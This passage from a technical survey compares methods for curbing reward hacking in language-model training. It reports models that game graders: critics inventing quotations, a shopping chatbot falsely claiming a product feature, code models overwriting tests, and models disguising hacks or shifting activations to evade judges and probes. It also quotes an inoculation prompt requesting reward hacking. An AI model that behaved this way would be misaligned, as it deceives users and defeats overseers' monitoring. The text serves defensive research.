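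The critic can hack the judge too. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for part of the judge's weakness. Training also took longer, partly because only about half of each batch trained the solver. A team can't avoid the longer training by adding an existing model as the critic, since critics that did not train alongside the solver helped little or not at all.

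These results come from a model judging problems with one right answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls it rater assistance when an AI points out flaws to human raters or does part of the rating for them. It warns that people find it harder to add anything when the AI alone judges better than they do.

More recent evidence from human raters is discouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by agents. They tested two kinds of help from a model. In one, the model offered three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, it split the question into smaller ones and answered the ones it was confident about.

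Overall accuracy hardly changed: it was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But on questions the model got wrong, the raters' majority answer was right 36.7% of the time without help and only 20.6% with the three answers. The smaller questions led to a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy stayed about the same because raters did better on questions the model got right. That improvement doesn't make up for the loss when a grader's job is to catch the model's mistakes.

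The comparison is observational, so the help may not account for the whole fall. The researchers also didn't test a critic that only looks for faults, which might make raters more suspicious instead of less. A team that gives its raters an assistant should at least check how well the raters judge answers already known to be wrong, because overall accuracy could look fine even if they do badly on those.

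### Training the model to write checkable answers

The trainer can also reward the model for answers that a weaker grader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible, and people who had 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them. The researchers then alternated between two kinds of training.

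1. Train a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. Train the larger model in two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

The sneaky solutions from each round help train the next verifier, so a trick that works once is less likely to work again. As the rounds went on, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

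The verifier has to be the right size. Training became unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover never became robust. The method also needs known answers to reward the two roles, so it doesn't suit a team that has only ratings. Such a team could still train on problems with known answers and test whether the clearer style carries over to other tasks.

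### Waiting for the outcome before rating

People often rate an answer before they know how it turned out. *RLHS* describes a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot which of three models has it. If customers rate the chat as soon as it ends, the chatbot can get a good rating by falsely claiming that one of them does. Hindsight simulation delays the rating until a language model has simulated what the customer would buy and whether the purchase would meet the requirement. The simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot said about the products, or the chatbot could still get a good rating by exaggerating.

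The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, with a language model playing the customers. They then had 200 people shop with one or the other.

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction when the chat ended (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
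| Regret, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |
| Value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The last measure counts an unsuitable purchase as −1, no purchase as 0 and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1. A team that looked only at the first row would have slightly preferred the chatbot that misled its customers.

Shopping suits this method because the outcome follows quickly and depends on a few known facts. A simulated tenant could also read one of the building manager's summaries and decide whether to take the lift, and the rater could then learn that the lift was unsafe. An outcome that takes months and depends on many decisions would be much harder to simulate. The simulation can also expose a false claim only if it includes the relevant facts.

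### Penalising the hacks that a monitor finds

If the reward still has a loophole, the trainer can add a monitor and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor detects a hack, but hacks it misses can persist. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied which monitors avoid this. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems that it could pass by redefining the function that runs the tests.

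The researchers tried simple penalties based on an LLM judge and on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, but most runs still ended in hacking. With the judge, the model learned to make its hacks look legitimate. It added a block of explanation after the code in 29% of these hacks, compared with 5% when no monitor was used. With the probe, the model first used hacks that the probe already missed, and then its internal representations changed in ways that made the probe miss more.

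A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as the real ones or better, even when the real ones had started out more accurate. The simulated monitors made mistakes at random, which left no pattern for a model to learn.

Some arithmetic helps to explain when a penalty works. A solution that passed the tests earned 3.5 in total, one that ran but failed earned 0.5, and a flag from the monitor cost 3. Honest attempts passed about 35% of the time. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time at random, the average rewards are

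- for a hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- for an honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

If the monitor is only 80% accurate, hacking gets an average reward of 1.1 and honest attempts get 0.95, so training favors hacking again. But if the trainer chooses easier problems, so that honest attempts pass half the time, their average rises to 1.4 and the weaker monitor is good enough. In experiments without a monitor, every run on the hardest problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest.

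More capable judges also helped, although all four judges compared had been about equally accurate before training. A model trained against the strongest, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of problems honestly, while one trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. For probes, screening out flagged answers worked better than penalising them. The trainer discards these answers, which gives the model less information about what the probe detects. Screening stopped the change in representations, but hacks that the probe had missed from the start still went undetected. Raising the penalty was risky, because in one heavily penalised set-up 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers.

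The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or a probe with screening. In medical chats, where the model had learned to agree with patients' wrong diagnoses, both monitors reduced this agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In short biographies, where the model had learned to invent facts, the improved judge cut the hacking rate by 86 percentage points, while the simple judge had made no difference. The improved probe cut it by 9 points because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged.

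These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers knew about. They also found that a model trained to evade one judge often fooled others. Three judges not used in its training were 30 to 34 points less accurate on its outputs, so a team that keeps a spare judge for its audit can't assume that judge is still reliable.

### Confining what the model learns from a hack

A trainer can also use a monitor without letting it affect the reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, GRAFT, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The monitor's verdict on an answer determines which of the model's parameters are trained on it.

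1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of new parameters, the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. Let the model answer the training prompts with both adapters switched on, and score the answers with the faulty reward as usual.
3. If the monitor flags an answer, update only the forget adapter, at double strength. Otherwise update both.
4. Alongside this, train the model with only the retain adapter switched on, using tasks that offer no shortcut, so that it learns to work without the other.
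5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

A flagged answer keeps its full reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its hacks from the monitor.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic game called Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target using each given number once. The model submitted its solution with a copy of the test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule against reusing numbers, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor detected only replaced tests.

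When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers during training, but almost never hacked after the researchers deleted the forget adapter. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training, measured on a version of the game without loopholes. When the researchers instead updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so the routing made the difference.

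The hacks that the monitor couldn't detect never became common under GRAFT. One likely reason is that replacing the test already earned full reward, so the model had nothing to gain from another hack. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some simpler environments with a 135-million-parameter model, undetected hacks appeared throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still suppressed them.

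Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the attempts contained hacks, and the monitor had labelled a fifth of those. When a prompt told the model to hack, the GRAFT version never did. The model before fine-tuning hacked about 30% of the time, as did a model trained on data with every hack removed. Without that prompt, most methods rarely hacked, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers point out that a model that won't hack when told to is not following its instructions, so this result isn't purely a benefit. Each method had only one training run.

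Models trained with GRAFT often solved fewer of the intended tasks than models trained with a penalty. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and are lost when the trainer deletes it. If the model comes to hack on every attempt, there are no honest answers left to learn from. The loss can be large. In a separate test on models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Gemma on programming answers that included hard-coded results. With GRAFT, Gemma then wrote correct code 32% of the time, compared with 63–67% for three versions of inoculation prompting.

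Ward and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. Each task took a single turn, and the monitors were simple rules with known blind spots. They also deliberately chose environments where penalties fail, so their results show that GRAFT can succeed where a penalty doesn't, but not how often a trainer would face such a case.

### Permitting the shortcut during training

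In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds a line to the training prompts that permits or requests the shortcut, then removes it before anyone uses the model. A model that hacks when the prompt asked for honest work is learning to disregard the prompt, but the added line makes the same answer obedient. One such prompt, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), explains that the training run is meant to find weak environments and adds, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". Trainers hope that the model won't hack unless somebody asks, and that the habit won't spread to worse conduct.

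In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on programming answers that all hard-coded the result of one visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on that test, the model later hacked less and wrote more correct solutions than after ordinary training on the same answers. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before training, probably because it still learned correct syntax from the answers.

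The exact wording of an inoculation prompt matters. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well for reducing sycophancy on maths problems, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several prompts on the original model and choosing the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. In four tests, prompts that produced more of this behaviour tended to inoculate better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The method failed in a fifth test, on a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

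Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the arithmetic game, two models hacked nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never after the researchers removed the prompt. Ward and colleagues tried several prompts on a version of the same game. The best one reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems with it than with GRAFT.

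An inoculated model can still hack, and other prompts may bring the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt still misbehaved under some system prompts, including a benign one. Africa and Holmes trained models on harmful advice with a form of inoculation and then typed the training prompt back in. In the cases where this test was informative, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned. When they replaced the English prompt with an invented token that users can't type, the rate fell to 8% or less. The token also worked on a set of reward hacks but not on sycophancy. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has nonetheless used ordinary inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

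An instruction-following agent may also learn to ignore part of its instructions if the prompt asks for a hack and the training answer is honest. Wichers and colleagues tested this by adding inoculation prompts to data that contained none of the unwanted behaviour. IFEval scores did not change when the data was code, but they fell when it was replies to Reddit posts. The honest code still followed the rest of the prompt, which may have limited the effect.

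A prompt that permits the shortcut without asking for it should carry less of this risk, because an honest answer doesn't violate the prompt. It may also protect less, since the prompts that produced the most unwanted behaviour tended to inoculate best. Anyone who trains with either kind of prompt should test how well the model follows instructions before and after training, including both requests and constraints.

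### Steering a finished model

Representation steering changes a model's internal activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. The model keeps whatever it learned from the reward, but steering can stop it from acting on what it learned. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* tested steering with Qwen3.5-27B on the impossible programming puzzles from *ImpossibleBench*.

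The researchers collected sentences in which the model decided to hack and others in which it declined to. From the average activations for each kind, they calculated a direction v that points towards hacking. For each token of the model's reasoning, the reading p is how far the activation h points in that direction. If p is above a threshold τ, they subtract the excess:

h′ = h − max(0, p − τ) × v.

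With a threshold of 3, for example, a reading of 5 drops to 3 and a reading of 1 stays at 1, so most of the model's reasoning is unchanged.

Without steering, the model hacked on 27% of the impossible tasks and solved 75% of the ordinary versions. Capping the activations in this way cut hacking to 3% or less with no significant change in the solve rate. The researchers got the best result, 0% hacking and an 82% solve rate, by training a direction to make honest statements more likely and adding it to every token.

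However, giving the model a written list of rules against reward hacking reduced the rate to 2%. The researchers expect written rules to become less effective in long sessions, which would favour steering, but in this test the rules did almost as well. Steering also requires labelled examples of hacking and access to the model's activations. The directions did reduce hacking on tasks written in ordinary language, after the researchers adjusted the thresholds. They studied only one model.

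A trainer can also steer the model's activations towards hacking during training, then remove the steering afterwards. This resembles inoculation prompting, since the steering already produces the behaviour and training therefore puts less pressure on the model to learn it. When Ward and colleagues tried this on the arithmetic game, it reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

### Choosing between the repairs

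A team's choice depends largely on whether it can improve the reward and whether it can recognise the hack.

| Repair | What it changes | Must somebody detect the hack first? |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | The reward | No, but the judge must be able to follow the critique |
| Checkable answers | The reward | No, but the trainer needs known answers |
| Rating after the outcome | The reward | No, but the simulation needs the facts |
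| Penalty from a monitor | The reward | Yes, for every kind of hack |
| Screening | What the model learns | Yes, for every kind of hack |
| GRAFT | What the model learns, and where | Yes, for at least some kinds |
| Inoculation prompting | What the model learns | Not in each answer, but the trainer must know what to permit |
| Steering after training | How the finished model behaves | Yes, in a set of labelled examples |

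CALIF, the intent check and rubric dropout also change the reward without requiring anyone to detect individual hacks. If a team has the resources for one of these, it is usually the better choice, because teams rarely know all the ways their model exploits the reward. When the reward can't be improved, inoculation is the easiest method to try because it needs only a line in the prompt, but the team then has to test whether other prompts bring the hack back.

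For a team that has a monitor, the choice of method depends mainly on how predictable the monitor's mistakes are. If they look random, a penalty is simpler than GRAFT and keeps more of the model's ability. If the monitor always misses the same kind of hack, a penalty will push the model towards that hack, so GRAFT is worth using despite its drawbacks. The team can also combine the two methods, as Ward and colleagues suggest, by using some monitors for penalties and others to decide which parameters to update.
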